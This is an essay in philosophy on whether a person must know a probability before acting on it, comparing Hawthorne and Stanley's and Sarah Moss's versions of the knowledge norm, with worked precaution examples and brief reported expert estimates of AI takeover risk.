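# Must You Know a Probability to Act on It? Knowledge Norms, High Stakes and AI Risk Estimates

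## What it means to act on a probability

Some philosophers propose that a person may treat something as a reason for acting only if she knows it. This rule is called the knowledge norm of action. But people who buy insurance, carry umbrellas or vote on safety laws seldom know what will happen, so they act on a judgement of how likely an outcome is. Philosophers disagree about whether the rule also applies to these judgements. If it does, a person may act on the judgement that rain is 20 percent likely only if she knows that it is 20 percent likely.

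Suppose an adviser tells an official that a catastrophe is 20 percent likely, and the official can order a precaution against it. Neither of them knows that the catastrophe will come, since both think it probably won't. Whether the official knows that it is 20 percent likely is a separate and much harder question. Easwaran (2018), in *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of the philosopher Sarah Moss's book of the same name, gives the everyday example of someone who knows that a restaurant is probably to the left without knowing that it is to the left.

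Members of the New York City Council were in roughly the official's position on 5 October 2026, when they held a hearing on a package of AI bills. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, told them that humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Another witness, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". The companies could not say how big the risk is. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports that a month earlier an Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10 percent. These figures do not all concern the same event, since humanity could lose control of AI and survive.

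### Confidence, evidence and ranges

Someone who calls an outcome "20 percent likely" may be reporting a credence of 0.2. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bayesians are philosophers and statisticians who study how credences ought to behave. Most accept two rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. First, at any one time, a person's credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, must be non-negative and sum to 1. Second, when she gets new evidence, she must lower her credence in the possibilities it rules out to zero and scale up the rest in proportion.

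Someone who breaks the first rule can lose money whatever happens. With a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, she would pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. She would pay $105 in total and get back $100 either way. But the two rules don't settle which credences a person should start with. Subjective Bayesians accept any starting credences that fit together, so on their view two officials could read the same file, end up at 2 percent and 20 percent, and both be reasoning correctly. Objective Bayesians want a further rule against bias in the starting credences. The best-known candidate, which is to spread confidence evenly unless there is a reason not to, has long been controversial.

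An epistemic probability is how likely a claim is given everything a person knows, however confident she actually is. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, give the example of a driver at a fork in the road who has asked five people the way to a restaurant. Three of them pointed left, which may make it 60 percent likely for her that the restaurant is on the left. If she is trusting, she may feel 90 percent sure, but her epistemic probability is still 60 percent. People don't always know their own epistemic probabilities. What someone knows might make a claim exactly 50 percent likely, and so make one contract a better deal than another, even though she has no idea that the probability is 50 percent.

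An official can be 20 percent confident of catastrophe when what she knows supports a probability of only 5 percent. She needs only a little self-awareness to know how confident she is, but to know that catastrophe is 20 percent likely, she has to judge correctly how strongly her evidence supports it.

Evidence can also be too thin to support any single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks how confident anyone should be that the Earth's average surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. One might answer 0.75, but it is hard to say why that is better than 0.75001. Some philosophers therefore represent a state of belief by a set of probabilities, which they picture as a committee whose members each hold a precise view.

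Evidence is ambiguous when it supports a range of probabilities but no single one. A standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is one third, but the evidence fits any probability of drawing blue from zero to two thirds. A range can still be informative. An official whose evidence supports a probability of catastrophe anywhere from 15 to 40 percent cannot give a single figure, but she can say that the probability is at least 15 percent.

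### What knowledge takes

Philosophers usually hold that a person knows a claim only if it is true, she believes it, and she has good grounds for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin and is confident, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would.

A true belief held on good grounds may still not be knowledge. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who takes a mirage for water, walks to the spot, and happens to find water there under a rock. The traveller's belief was reasonable, but it was true only by luck. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963, and philosophers have since tried to state the missing condition, but no definition has won wide acceptance. For most purposes, it is enough to say that knowledge requires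 a belief that is true, has good grounds, and isn't true merely by luck.

Two of these carry over to probabilities without much trouble. An official who draws "20 percent" out of a hat does not know that catastrophe is 20 percent likely, even if her evidence happens to support exactly that. Nor does one who relies on a careful-looking calculation in which two errors cancel out. Truth is the awkward one. The catastrophe will either happen or not, so what would make "it is 20 percent likely" true? Easwaran calls this the biggest worry about the whole idea of knowing probabilities. If the claim is about epistemic probability there is a fairly simple answer: it is true when what the official knows makes catastrophe 20 percent likely. A quiet decade afterwards would not show that she had been wrong. (Moss answers differently, by treating the thing known as itself probabilistic.)

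### Norms and excuses

A norm is a rule that fixes when an act or a state of mind is permissible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes the three most discussed, which govern asserting, believing and acting. Hawthorne and Stanley defend the one for acting, and a lottery example shows why they find it attractive. A woman holds one of 10,000 tickets for a single $5,000 prize. She reasons that her ticket will lose, that a losing ticket is worth nothing, and that she should therefore sell it for a cent. Her premise is 99.99 percent likely, but her reasoning is absurd. Hawthorne and Stanley explain this by saying that she did not know the ticket would lose, and that selling it for a cent would have been sensible if she had known.

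A Bayesian can also explain this case without mentioning knowledge. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so a cent is a bad price. Hawthorne and Stanley therefore add a case in which the price is good. Someone offers $5 for a ticket with an average return of $2, and the owner sells because "it will lose". Selling is right, but her reason still seems faulty. The Bayesian can reply that she made a mistake about probability by treating a very likely outcome as certain. I doubt this reply would settle the matter for someone who already finds it natural to talk about knowledge here, but it means that the lottery cases alone don't force anyone to accept the norm.

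Someone can break a norm without deserving blame for it. Hawthorne and Stanley hold that a person who rushes out of the door with an umbrella, with no time to learn whether there is any real chance of rain, breaks the norm but has an excuse. They compare her to a man with inconsistent beliefs who is busy fending off an axe-murderer. Nobody blames him for not sorting out his beliefs just then, but they are still inconsistent. The excuse is much weaker for people who are aware that they lack the relevant knowledge. For example, a doctor who uses a needle while aware that he does not know it to be safe cannot defend himself by pointing out that it turned out to be safe.

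Defenders of a knowledge norm for assertion also classify awkward cases as excusable violations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply has drawn heavy criticism for being too general. The criticism is fair, because if a defender can call every awkward case an excusable violation, it becomes hard to say what would count against the norm.

The rule's "only if" makes knowledge necessary, so a person may not rely on a claim she doesn't know. A separate thesis makes knowledge sufficient, so a person who knows a claim is in a good enough position to rely on it. Hawthorne and Stanley accept both, but they limit sufficiency to choices where the best option depends on whether the claim is true. Even then, the person is only permitted to use what she knows as a reason, and other reasons may outweigh it. The philosophers Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend sufficiency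 and question necessity. Necessity matters to an official who doesn't know the risk, while sufficiency matters to one who does and wonders whether she needs to look further.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when rain is 60 percent likely. Taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The calculation is the same whether the probabilities are credences, physical chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

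The official's choice has the same structure. Let the catastrophe cost L = 100 units, and let p be its probability. The precaution costs C = 5 units, which she pays whether or not the catastrophe comes, and it removes a fraction r = 0.5 of the risk. Without the precaution the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is C + p × (1 − r) × L. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

p × r × L > C, that is, when p > C / (r × L) = 5 / (0.5 × 100) = 10 percent.

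Ten percent is the break-even probability. At 20 percent, the precaution saves 10 units on average and costs 5.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it, including its cost | Net gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 33% | 33 | 21.5 | 11.5 |

Meteorologists have used a similar model since the 1960s to work out what a forecast is worth. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) describes the usual version, in which protection removes the whole loss and the break-even probability is C / L. The official's precaution works only half the time, so her break-even probability is twice C / L.

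In Stephenson's simulated example of a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, a forecaster who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on about 8 percent of harmless days, but one who wants to limit very large losses should accept them on about 23 percent. An official with the second aim would presumably act at a probability below 10 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility, along with infinite value, goods that are difficult to compare, and imprecise probabilities. The example of the official avoids most of these challenges by assuming that the loss is finite and that the units measure everything the official cares about.

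It also shows that she does not need the figure of 20 percent. If the figure were 15 or 30 percent instead, she should still order the precaution, because her choice depends only on whether the probability is above or below 10 percent. A decisive probability claim is a probability judgement strong enough to settle the choice, and in this case it is "at least 10 percent" (at exactly 10 percent the two options tie). She could know that claim without knowing whether the probability is 20 percent.

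### Two pictures of the official's choice

On what Hawthorne and Stanley call a standard picture, the official's credences and values determine what she should do. If her credence in catastrophe is 0.2, she should order the precaution, whether or not she knows that catastrophe is 20 percent likely. Knowledge isn't necessary on this picture, because high confidence can make an act rational without it. It isn't sufficient either, because a person can know something without being confident enough to make acting on it rational.

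On the opposing view, knowledge is what entitles a person to rely on a claim. The main evidence is how people criticise each other. In one example, Hannah's husband goes missing in a war, and after five years she reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries. When he comes home, he can complain that she did not *know* he was dead, and her good grounds for believing it do not seem to answer his complaint. Cases like this make it plausible that people hold each other to a standard of knowledge, at least about plain facts. They are weaker evidence about probabilities, because people hardly ever say "you didn't know that it was 20 percent likely".

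The two pictures can involve the same arithmetic. Hawthorne and Stanley allow that expected utility determines what it is rational to do, provided that the probabilities are epistemic and that whatever a person knows gets probability 1. Their norm governs what she may treat as her reason for acting. An official whose 20 percent estimate came from two errors that cancel out may therefore order the right precaution for a reason she was not entitled to use. The norm applies equally to a colleague who refuses the precaution because the risk is "only 2 percent". If nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is, he is no more entitled to rely on his figure than she is on hers.

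It remains open whether the official must know the probability before she may act on it, and whether the size of the possible loss affects whether she knows it. Suppose her evidence is just good enough for knowledge when a mistake would mean a loss of one unit. Is the same evidence good enough when the loss would be a hundred units? Philosophers who accept pragmatic encroachment think it may not be, because they hold that whether a person knows something depends partly on the practical stakes.

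## Two versions of the rule that the probability must be known

Philosophers have defended two versions of the probabilistic knowledge norm, the rule that a person must know a probability before she may act on it. Both extend a rule about plain facts. In Hawthorne and Stanley's version, the official must know a fact about her evidence, namely that what she knows makes catastrophe 20 percent likely. In Moss's (2018) version, her 20 percent confidence can itself be knowledge.

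### The rule for plain facts

In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley call the knowledge norm of action the Action-Knowledge Principle: treat a claim p as a reason for acting only if you know that p. They support it with the ways people ordinarily criticize each other, such as criticizing the woman who would sell her lottery ticket for a cent. When John cancels his health insurance because he feels healthy, his mother can berate him by pointing out that he doesn't know he won't fall ill. A sous-chef told to take a cake out if it is done looks incompetent when he does so without knowing whether it is, even if the cake is perfect. A surgeon may be right to perform a risky operation but wrong to do so on the grounds that the patient will not die.

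Perhaps these people lack a justified belief rather than knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that people ordinarily criticise each other by saying "you didn't know that" and hardly ever mention "justified belief", which is a philosopher's phrase. This is some evidence for their rule, but John's mother could equally have told him "you might well fall ill", which is a remark about probability.

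Hawthorne and Stanley count knowledge as sufficient too, but only in choices they call p-dependent. A choice is p-dependent when the best option supposing p is true differs from the best option supposing p is false. The choice facing the woman with the ticket depends in this sense on whether the ticket will lose. If it will, she should take the cent, and if it won't, she should keep the ticket. Her choice doesn't depend on the ticket's colour. Under their Reason-Knowledge Principle, a person facing a p-dependent choice may properly use p as a reason if she knows that p, and may not if she doesn't.

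Hawthorne and Stanley give probability 1 to whatever a person knows, partly so that someone who knows two things can come to know that both are true by inferring it. Suppose a woman is 90 percent confident that one law is in force, 90 percent confident that a second law is, and 80 percent confident that both are. If 90 percent were enough for knowledge in her situation and 80 percent were not, she could know that the first law is in force and know that the second is, but not know that both are, even after drawing the inference. This can't happen if knowledge requires probability 1.

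The problem with this view is that it seems to require a person to bet on anything she knows, at any odds. Hawthorne and Stanley suggest two possible replies. The first is that she might no longer have knowledge when a great deal is at stake, as philosophers who accept pragmatic encroachment believe. The second is that she might be right to take such a bet but show a dangerous habit in doing so, since she would take it just as readily when she only seemed to know.

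### Schiffer's umbrella

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer objected that a person can be completely justified in carrying an umbrella even though her credence in rain is only 0.4 and she doesn't know that it will rain. A Bayesian can explain why she is right to take it (getting wet is bad enough, and carrying an umbrella is little trouble) without using the concept of knowledge.

Hawthorne and Stanley reply that her reason for taking the umbrella is that rain is likely enough to make it worth carrying, not that it will rain. If she had believed that it would rain, she would have cancelled the walk. She may act on her reason if she knows that rain is that likely. Knowing only that there is some chance of rain would not be enough, because there nearly always is.

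They use "likely" to mean epistemic probability. For the driver at the fork, the restaurant is 60 percent likely to be on the left. She may turn left because it is more likely to be there, provided she knows that it is more likely. She may not turn left on the grounds that the restaurant *is* there.

This reply raises a question about another case they use as evidence, in which Hannah follows a hunch and leads her friend Sarah down the wrong street. Sarah complains that Hannah shouldn't have come this way, since she didn't know that the restaurant was here. If a likelihood can be a good reason, why can't Hannah answer that she knew it was fairly likely? Hawthorne and Stanley respond that "fairly likely" may not be good enough when she could have stopped to ask. They add that in ordinary life, people who don't know where a restaurant is seldom have evidence that makes one street almost certain.

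The second point is plausible, but it weakens the argument from everyday criticism. If people who lack knowledge also nearly always have a probability well below 1, then "you didn't know" is a fair complaint on either theory. Someone who thinks that only probabilities matter can accept all of these criticisms as a handy way of telling people they took too big a risk.

### Facts about the town and facts about oneself

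A driver who knows that the restaurant is on the left acts on a fact about the town, but if she knows only that it is probably on the left, she seems to act on a fact about herself, namely that her knowledge supports one answer more than the other. It would be strange if a person's reasons were about the world when she was certain and about herself whenever she was not.

Hawthorne and Stanley answer that the second driver could also act on facts about the town. She could turn left because three out of five people told her that the restaurant was there, a fact that isn't about probability. They think that whenever someone properly acts on a known epistemic probability, she also knows the facts that produce it and could have acted on those instead.

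Hawthorne and Stanley give the same answer to another of Schiffer's objections, that animals and young children seem to act sensibly under uncertainty without having any concept of chance. They say such creatures could act on the underlying facts, though they do not concede that any exist. They add that nobody needs a course in probability theory to understand "there's a decent chance of rain".

The answer makes their version less demanding than it looks. If the driver may turn left because three people out of five pointed that way, she can satisfy the rule without any view about the probability. An official who knows of three near-misses in the past year could likewise order the precaution because of them. The rule would only stop her from giving "20 percent" as her reason if she didn't know that figure. But people who disagree about a risk often agree on the facts and dispute how strongly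 those facts support the conclusion. An official who cites only the near-misses in such a dispute leaves out the judgement her choice depends on.

### Cresto's objection

In *On Reasons and Epistemic Rationality*, Cresto (2010) questions only the extension of the general principle to probabilities. As she reads it, this extension requires the driver to know that P(p | K) = r for some number r, where K is everything the driver knows and P(p | K) is the probability of p given K. Cresto thinks there are grounds to call this "a problematic demand".

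The demand could cause trouble because people don't always know their own epistemic probabilities, as Hawthorne and Stanley accept. Suppose the driver thinks that four of her five informants pointed left, when the fourth was actually waving to a friend. She thinks she knows something she doesn't, so she is mistaken about what K contains. She may calculate correctly and still get 80 percent when the right answer is 60.

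Adding another layer of probability doesn't obviously help. If the driver can't tell whether the probability is 60 or 80 percent, she can ask how likely each figure is, but the rule would then require her to know that too.

Not requiring r to be an exact number avoids some of the problem. Hawthorne and Stanley require only that the driver know that the restaurant is more likely, or *sufficiently* likely, to be on the left, and she could know that without being able to choose between 60 and 80 percent. Some of the problem remains, because a person can also be wrong, or right by luck, about whether her evidence makes something likely enough.

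### Confidence that is itself knowledge

Moss holds that a 0.4 credence in rain can be knowledge, just as a full belief can. This sounds like a category mistake to many philosophers, who think of credences as more or less accurate rather than true or false. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, gives an example that makes the idea more natural. One person knows that a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and sets her credence at 0.6. Another person has the same credence because he trusts an expert on coins, but this time the expert never inspected the coin and made up the number. Both credences are reasonable and correct, but only the first person seems to know how likely the coin is to land heads. An official would be in the second person's position if her normally reliable adviser had guessed.

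*From outside of ethics* (Smartt 2019) recounts one of Moss's own cases. Alice takes part in a psychology study and receives an injection of adrenaline without learning what it is. When she meets her friend Bert, she notices her fluttering nerves and becomes confident that she finds him attractive. She probably does, but the injection caused her confidence. Her credence has the same defect as the thirsty traveller's belief about the water under the rock.

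On the usual view, someone who is 60 percent confident that Amy is in Amsterdam partly believes a plain claim. Moss thinks that she fully believes something else, which Moss calls a probabilistic content. This is a set of probability spaces, each consisting of a stock of possibilities, the claims one can make about them, and a probability for every such claim. It is nearly as accurate, and simpler, to think of a set of probability functions, that is, of complete assignments of probabilities to claims. Two examples are:

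- "Amy is 60 percent likely to be in Amsterdam": {P : P(Amy is in Amsterdam) = 0.6}
- "Amy is more likely than not to be in Amsterdam": {P : P(Amy is in Amsterdam) > 0.5}

Greco's *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss* essentially describes a state of belief, on Moss's account, as a committee whose members each hold a precise view. A person believes a probabilistic content when every member's view is in the set of probability functions that makes up that content. Someone who is 60 percent confident that Amy is there therefore also believes that Amy is more likely than not to be there, because every function that assigns 60 percent assigns more than 50 percent. The account also covers creatures without a concept of chance. On Moss's view, to have a credence is already to believe a probabilistic content, so a child who is fairly confident of rain believes one without having to think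 about probabilities.

Readers who find these sets too strange can still accept half of the view. Pavese (2020) points out in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action* that a person could accept that credences can be knowledge without accepting that their contents are probabilistic, or the reverse.

### What the ticket holder is thinking about

Moss denies that a probabilistic content is a claim about physical chances, anyone's evidence or anyone's confidence. The lottery shows how this differs from Hawthorne and Stanley's version. Suppose the ticket's owner turns down the cent because the ticket might win. On Hawthorne and Stanley's account, her reason is that, given what she knows, the ticket has a 1 in 10,000 probability of winning, so her reason is partly about her. On Moss's account, her reason is about the ticket, not about her or her evidence, and the owner would presumably say the same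 if asked.

Disagreements give Moss a stronger argument. If one person is 60 percent confident that Amy is in Amsterdam and another is 20 percent confident, they seem to disagree. Smartt reports that Moss objects to the usual view of credences because it has difficulty explaining this, since on that view both people have attitudes to the same claim. Hawthorne and Stanley's version has a similar difficulty. The official thinks catastrophe is 20 percent likely and her colleague thinks it is 2 percent likely. If each means "given what I know", they could both be right, yet each thinks the other is mistaken. On Moss's view they clearly conflict, because no probability function gives catastrophe a probability of both 20 and 2 percent.

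Advice raises the same issue. As Greco explains, Moss starts from a familiar picture of conversation in which the listener comes to believe the same thing that the speaker believes and says. An adviser who tells the official "it's 20 percent likely" seems to pass on a belief in this way. But if the adviser's remark is about the adviser's knowledge, and the official's new belief is about the official's own knowledge, they do not share a belief.

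A defender of Hawthorne and Stanley could say that in such conversations "likely" means likely given everything the group's members know between them. This reading would restore the disagreement and the shared belief, but it would also make the probability harder to know, because the official would have to weigh evidence she may never have seen.

Moss has more trouble explaining how this kind of knowledge can be true, as knowledge has to be, because she has given up the simple answer that "20 percent likely" is true when the evidence makes it so. Her own answer, which Pavese sets out, is deflationary. Saying it is true that rain is likely adds nothing to saying that rain is likely. Smartt objects that this explains too little. He imagines two friends who both know, by Moss's standards, that it is 60 percent likely that Amy is in Amsterdam. One of them visits a wizard and becomes omniscient.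 She now knows where Amy is, so she should resist saying that her friend knows it to be 60 percent likely. It is odd that learning everything could make someone lose a piece of knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley can avoid this result, because the omniscient friend can still agree that Amy's being in Amsterdam is 60 percent likely *given what the other friend knows*.

So Moss better explains what people disagree about when they argue over probabilities, while Hawthorne and Stanley better explain what makes one of them right. The difference will often be small for a single official with a single body of evidence, because both versions require her to have the probability right, on good grounds and not by luck.

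### Moss's two norms

Moss has one norm for reasons and another for decisions. Pettigrew, who worked from the manuscript of her book, states them in roughly these terms:

- **Norm for reasons.** A person's credences can give her a reason for a choice only if they count as knowledge.
- **Norm for decisions.** Let the set S of probability functions represent the strongest probabilistic content that a person knows. She may choose an option if and only if the correct decision theory for imprecise credences would permit that option to someone whose state of belief was S.

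Moss's norm for decisions goes beyond Hawthorne and Stanley's norm, which governs only what a person may treat as her reason. Under Moss's norm, what a person may do also depends partly on what she knows. An official might have a credence of exactly 0.2 in catastrophe but know only that its probability is between 2 and 50 percent. Her credence favours the precaution, but under Moss's norm, whether she may act on it depends on how people should choose when they know only a range, and philosophers disagree about that.

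Moss applies both norms to a problem from the philosopher L. A. Paul about life-changing experiences. Paul argues that some people can't know what it is like to be a parent until they become one, so they can't know beforehand how much they would value it, and can't work out the expected utility of having a child. The natural reply is to treat this value as one more uncertain thing. In Pettigrew's simplified example, someone thinking of adopting a child learns that 10 percent of parents value being a parent at 10 units, 60 percent value it at 3, and 30 percent value it at −12. If she matches her credences to these figures, her expected value is

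0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If remaining childless counts as zero, she should not adopt.

Moss objects that these credences are not knowledge. The figures come from parents in general, but the person also belongs to many narrower groups, such as adoptive parents or parents with a circle of family and friends like hers. She can't rule out that the figures for one of those groups are quite different. Moss compares this to a well-known case in which a traveller looks at a real barn in a county full of barn façades. He can't tell real barns from façades, so he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

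A modest difference between groups would change the answer. If 20 percent of the parents most like her were unhappy and 70 percent were in the middle group, the expected value would be +0.7, and she should adopt. So under the norm for reasons, she can't cite −0.8 as her reason for not adopting, and under the norm for decisions, she isn't bound by it. Moss thinks that for a trivial choice, such as whether to try Vegemite or Marmite, the narrower groups aren't relevant and ordinary statistics can give a person knowledge. On her view, the stakes therefore affect what a person knows.

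The argument applies to much more than parenthood. Pettigrew describes a doctor choosing a treatment for a serious illness. In trials, the treatment cured 98 percent of patients, and the other 2 percent got much worse. The patient also belongs to narrower groups, so on Moss's view the doctor's 98 percent credence isn't knowledge and can't be a reason for treating. This seems awkward, since doctors rely on trials all the time. A defender of Moss might reply that the doctor knows something weaker, perhaps that a cure is at least 80 percent likely, and needs nothing more. Whether this reply works depends on how much cure rates could differ among the narrower groups.

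Greco questions how Moss reaches these verdicts. Her account relies heavily on contextualism, here the view that words such as "know" and "probable" express different things in different settings. She needs it to explain how a speaker can truly say that every ticket in a fair lottery is a probable loser, and also truly say that the winning ticket is not one. Greco argues that if the words are that flexible, there will also be settings in which one can truly say that statistics let a person know how she would probably experience parenthood. This leaves open why the stricter setting should guide the person's choice.

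Moss answers some cases with a moral rule that people often have a duty to bear in mind that an individual may be an exception to the statistics about her group. Greco agrees that they often do, but thinks this explains less than Moss wants. It doesn't help classify difficult cases, and it probably has no bearing on someone thinking about her own future as a parent, where nobody is at risk of being treated unfairly. He calls this a minor quibble in a very favourable review. It is a larger problem for anyone using the norm to settle a practical question, because two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the setting calls for a strict or a loose sense of "know".

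### The exact figure, a range or a decisive claim

Neither version gives much reason to demand an exact figure, even though the usual example, "it is 20 percent likely", contains one. The net gain from the official's precaution is 50p − 5 units, where p is the probability of catastrophe, so her break-even probability is 10 percent. She needs to know only whether the gain is positive.

| What the official knows about the probability | Net gain from the precaution | Does this settle the choice? |
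|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 20% | 5 | Yes, in favour |
| It is between 15% and 30% | 2.5 to 10 | Yes, in favour |
| It is at least 10% | 0 to 45 | Yes, in favour (a tie at exactly 10%) |
| It is between 2% and 8% | −4 to −1 | Yes, against |
| It is between 2% and 50% | −4 to 20 | No |

Hawthorne and Stanley's definition of dependence leads to the same conclusion. If an official knows that the probability is between 15 and 30 percent, her choice doesn't depend on whether it is exactly 20 percent, because the precaution is the best option either way. If she knows much less, her choice does depend on whether the probability is at least 10 percent. That is the claim she would most like to know, and it has the same form as their walker's reason for taking the umbrella, that rain is likely *enough*.

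The two versions differ over what a range is. On Hawthorne and Stanley's account, there may be a precise epistemic probability, say 22 percent, that the official cannot work out, so she knows only that it lies between 15 and 30 percent. On Moss's account, the range can be the whole content of what she knows, and there need not be a precise probability within it. The difference does not matter for an official whose entire range lies above 10 percent, since she should order the precaution on either account.

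Weaker claims are usually easier to know. An official who believes that catastrophe is exactly 20 percent likely is wrong if her evidence supports 21 percent, while one who believes that it is at least 10 percent likely has much more room for error. But if she deduced the weaker claim solely from an estimate of 20 percent that came from two cancelling errors, she doesn't know that claim either. She needs grounds that would still support it if she discovered those errors.

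How much she has to know also depends on her options. If the precaution cost 1 unit instead of 5, the break-even probability would be 2 percent, and an official who knew only that the probability was between 2 and 50 percent would know enough to order it. With more options, she may have to know more. Suppose she could instead order a stronger precaution, which costs 15 units and removes 90 percent of the risk. The stronger precaution has the lower expected loss only if catastrophe is more than 25 percent likely. If she knows only that the probability is between 15 and 30 percent, she knows that she should order a precaution, but not which one. She still doesn't need an exact figure, since also knowing that the probability is below 25 percent would be enough to choose the weaker precaution.

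A weak claim of this kind may not settle an official's choice. Rich (2021), in *The key to the knowledge norm of action is ambiguity*, argues that this is no reason to give up the rule that people should act only on what they know. In her view, the most plausible model of what people know is often an ambiguous state, which calls for a decision theory made for ambiguity rather than ordinary expected utility theory. She uses this idea to answer examples by Mueller and Ross that seem to show a person can act properly without the knowledge the rule requires.

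## Whether knowledge is too much to ask

### Elvis and his shoes

Mueller and Ross (2017), in *Knowledge Dethroned*, take as their main example Elvis, who worries that rain will ruin his blue suede shoes and wonders whether to buy an umbrella. Rich, who reconstructs their argument, gives the payoffs. The umbrella costs Elvis 20 units whatever the weather. Without it he loses nothing on a dry day and 50.01 units if it rains. If p is the probability of rain, buying is better when

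p × 50.01 > 20, that is, when p > 20 / 50.01 ≈ 0.39992.

Elvis has a credence of 0.4 in rain, and the probability of rain given what he knows is exactly 0.4. His credence is therefore correct, and it is only just high enough to favour buying.

| Probability of rain | Expected loss with the umbrella | Expected loss without it | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 20 | 17.50 | Don't buy |
| 0.39 | 20 | 19.50 | Don't buy |
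| 0.39992 | 20 | 20.00 | Tie |
| 0.40 | 20 | 20.004 | Buy |
| 0.45 | 20 | 22.50 | Buy |

Mueller and Ross deny that Elvis knows that rain is at least 0.39992 likely. They argue that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong in holding the belief. Nobody can judge evidence to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Elvis's evidence could easily have supported a probability of 0.39 while his credence stayed at 0.4, and he would then have been wrong to think that he should buy. His belief is unsafe, so it isn't knowledge. But buying has the higher expected utility, so they conclude that he acts properly when he buys.

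Hawthorne and Stanley answered Schiffer's umbrella case by saying that the walker knows that rain is likely enough. They can't give the same answer here, because Elvis doesn't know that the relevant probability is high enough. Dropping the demand for an exact figure doesn't help either, because "at least 0.39992" is already the weakest claim that would settle his choice.

At 0.4, buying saves Elvis four thousandths of a unit on average, and few people will have a firm opinion about whether he must buy. One might object that the case is therefore too close to show much. But he has to either buy or not, and he doesn't know whether the probability of rain is above or below 0.39992. If he needs to know which option is better given that probability, he can't properly choose either on that basis.

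How often people are in Elvis's position depends on how far off their estimates could easily be. If an official puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent and could easily be wrong by 5 points, she can still know that it is at least 10 percent, her break-even probability. If she could easily be wrong by 15 points, she can't know this, even though her estimate is twice the break-even probability. The difference between her options is then no longer trivial, since the precaution would lose 2.5 units on average if the probability were 5 percent and gain 12.5 if it were 35 percent.

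### Rich's reply

Rich divides the argument into two premises:

1. Elvis does not know that rain is at least 0.39992 likely.
2. To find out what he should do, one should ask which option maximises expected utility on a credence of exactly 0.4.

She replies that each premise is convincing in some versions of the story, but no version makes both convincing, at least to someone who takes the knowledge norm seriously.

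Suppose that Elvis has just checked a reliable weather website, which uses a great deal of data and puts the probability of rain at 0.4. The second premise is then convincing, since expected utility theory works best when people know the probabilities, and maximising expected utility is a sensible way for him to choose. But in this version Elvis's belief is correct, precise and well formed, so Rich sees little reason to deny that he knows the probability, which makes the first premise unconvincing.

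Suppose Elvis half remembers a week-old forecast and sees a grey sky. What he knows may support only a range of probabilities for rain, from 0.35 to 0.45. Rich thinks real cases are usually like this, because an exact epistemic probability has to come from exact inputs. Elvis may know, for example, that rain in the next town makes rain in Memphis more likely, but not how much more likely. If his evidence supports only a range, it isn't true that rain is exactly 0.4 likely, so he can't know that it is. But then he also has little reason to base his choice on exactly 0.4.

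Elvis may not believe that the probability of rain is exactly 0.4. Mueller and Ross describe him as someone who can't track probabilities perfectly, and if he is aware of this, he probably wouldn't insist on a single number. He may instead think the probability is between 0.3 and 0.5. In that case, he doesn't know the decisive claim because he doesn't believe it. The usual expected utility calculation requires a single probability, so he can't use it to decide what to do.

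The version that Mueller and Ross intended is the hardest for Rich. Elvis's evidence supports exactly 0.4, his credence is exactly 0.4, and he has been as careful as anyone could be, but he could still easily have been wrong. Rich answers that if knowledge requires safety, Elvis has made a mistake, because people should believe only what they know. He could have avoided it by relying on a weaker claim, such as that the probability of rain is within a few points of 0.4, which he does seem to know. But Rich points out that it is unclear how the safety condition should apply to probabilities without making knowledge of them too rare. Knowledge of probabilities may not require such strict safety, and if it doesn't, Elvis may know the decisive claim.

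If Elvis relies on a range that includes the break-even probability, he needs some way to choose. Mueller and Ross consider a rule that permits either option whenever each would be best on some probability he can't rule out. They reject it because it doesn't tell him what to do and because someone could exploit him. The rule would permit him to buy the umbrella, sell it back for slightly less, and keep repeating this, losing money each time. Rich replies that this is only one of many rules for choosing under ambiguity. Others rank all of a person's options consistently, so nobody who follows them can be exploited in this way.

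Rich's reply shows that someone can accept the knowledge norm and still have a precise theory of choice, but it is less likely to persuade someone who has not already accepted the norm. In the hardest version, Rich relies on the principle that people should believe only what they know, and a critic who thinks Elvis acts properly will probably also think he believes properly. Rich openly argues from the norm, and she advises philosophers who put knowledge at the centre of their theories to give up expected utility theory if it conflicts with the norm.

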